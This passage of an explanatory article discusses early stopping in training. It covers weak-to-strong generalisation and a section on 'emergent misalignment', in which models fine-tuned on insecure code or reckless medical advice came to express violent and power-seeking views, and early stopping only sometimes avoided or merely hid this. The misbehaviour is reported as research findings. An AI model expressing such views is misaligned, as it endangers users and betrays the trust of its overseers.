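At t = 7 the strong model's error is about a ninth of the supervisor's, but with unlimited training the two errors are equal. Oliveira and Paquette prove, for their formulas, that no stopping time can bring the error below the square of the supervisor's error, which is 0.01 here, and that a suitable stopping time comes within a constant factor of this limit when the rule has a single level of complexity.

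For rules that mix several levels of complexity, any stopping time in the window still helps, provided the supervisor is wide enough to represent every part of the rule. The window runs from when the strong model has learned the most complex part until it reaches the limit of the supervisor's capacity. If a small part of the rule lies beyond that limit, the strong model may beat its supervisor by no more than a constant factor, no matter when training stops.

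Even with a capable supervisor, the simple and complex parts can require incompatible stopping times. In one example with d inputs, the strong model takes so long to learn a small complex part that it also copies the supervisor's mistakes about the large simple part. The supervisor's error is of order d^(−3), and the strong model's error is at best of order d^(−5), whereas the square of the supervisor's error would be of order d^(−6).

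The formulas are approximations that matched simulations closely, but Oliveira and Paquette have not proved that they hold exactly for the networks. The model also assumes unlimited data, which makes late copying inevitable, though it may be avoidable with limited data. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that when data are abundant, a strong model that stops training early fits all the correctly labelled examples and none of the wrongly labelled ones. But they don't find early stopping strictly necessary for beating the supervisor.

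### Fine-tuning that spreads bad behaviour

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrow task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it express violent and power-seeking views on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein asked whether a model learns the task before it becomes misaligned more broadly.

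Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Each run made a single pass through the data in about 40 steps, and they trained nearly every model twice with different random seeds. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on secure code. Another language model then used a scale from 0 to 10 to score each fine-tuned model's completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. They counted a run as misaligned if insecure code led to significantly worse scores than secure code. This happened in 7 of 23 runs, and in both runs for only two models.

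For those seven runs, they looked for the latest checkpoint with no significant difference. The last column shows what share of its final ability to write insecure code the model had at that checkpoint.

| Model | Run | Latest safe step | Share of the task learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
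| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided the misbehaviour and kept at least 90% of the task. Seven runs are too few to estimate this rate precisely. Even if they were independent, five successes in seven would be compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 96%, and runs of the same model are not independent.

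"Safe" means only that a statistical test found no difference. In its other run, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse after training on insecure code but counted as not misaligned because the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a gap of 1.02 points. Picking the latest checkpoint that passes also favours checkpoints that pass by luck. The safe step differed by a factor of two between the two Qwen3-235B runs, so a stopping time from one run may be wrong for the next. Anyone who uses this method has to know beforehand which misbehaviour to look for and measure it during every run.

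The choice of test matters too. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, 13 runs got significantly worse. Early stopping could avoid this in 11 of them, after the model had learned 99% of the task on average. In the other two, the model became less truthful before it had learned more than 6% of the task.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice gave much worse results. All 12 models became misaligned on the sentence completions, and none had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of its progress on the training loss. Where safe checkpoints existed, they had 39% of that progress on average. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medical recklessness is too close to the behaviour the test measures for a model to learn one without the other. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title, that the order of learning helps only when the unwanted behaviour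 is a side effect of the task.

Early stopping may also hide the behaviour without removing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein instructed the models to act as if they were evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the 36% of the model trained on secure code than to the 74% of the fully trained one. But under several such instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave them 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the secure-code model's 21% to 27%.

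Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them access to checkpoints, so customers cannot go back to an earlier one. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Fresh text and repeated text

Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, which uses most texts only once or twice, as Zhou and colleagues note. On the first pass, every batch is new to the model, so its error on a batch just before the update is an error on new data, and no gap can open between training and validation error. Early stopping then has little overfitting to prevent, and developers end training mainly because further training would cost too much for the improvement it brings.

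Training for a single pass does not protect a model from errors that many examples share. Burns and colleagues' strong models got worse during the first pass, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments the misbehaviour appeared within 40 steps of fresh examples. In both cases, each new example could reinforce the same unwanted pattern. A validation set drawn from the same data would not have revealed the problem, because the model was getting better at predicting that data.

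Memorisation becomes possible again when text is scarce and training repeats it. Favero and colleagues trained a language model with 165 million weights on 64 to 1,024 short Wikipedia passages, totalling 16,384 to 262,144 characters, so the model had at least 600 weights per character. Its validation error fell and then rose suddenly, at about the time the model began to reproduce its training passages. The number of training steps before this rise was proportional to the amount of text.

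If the same law held for ordinary pretraining with a fixed batch size, the number of safe passes through the text would not depend on how much text there is, and developers could measure it on a small sample. But this was a diffusion model, which learns to fill in randomly hidden characters. It fills different gaps each time it sees a passage, whereas a model that predicts the next word makes the same predictions each time and could memorise the passage in fewer passes.
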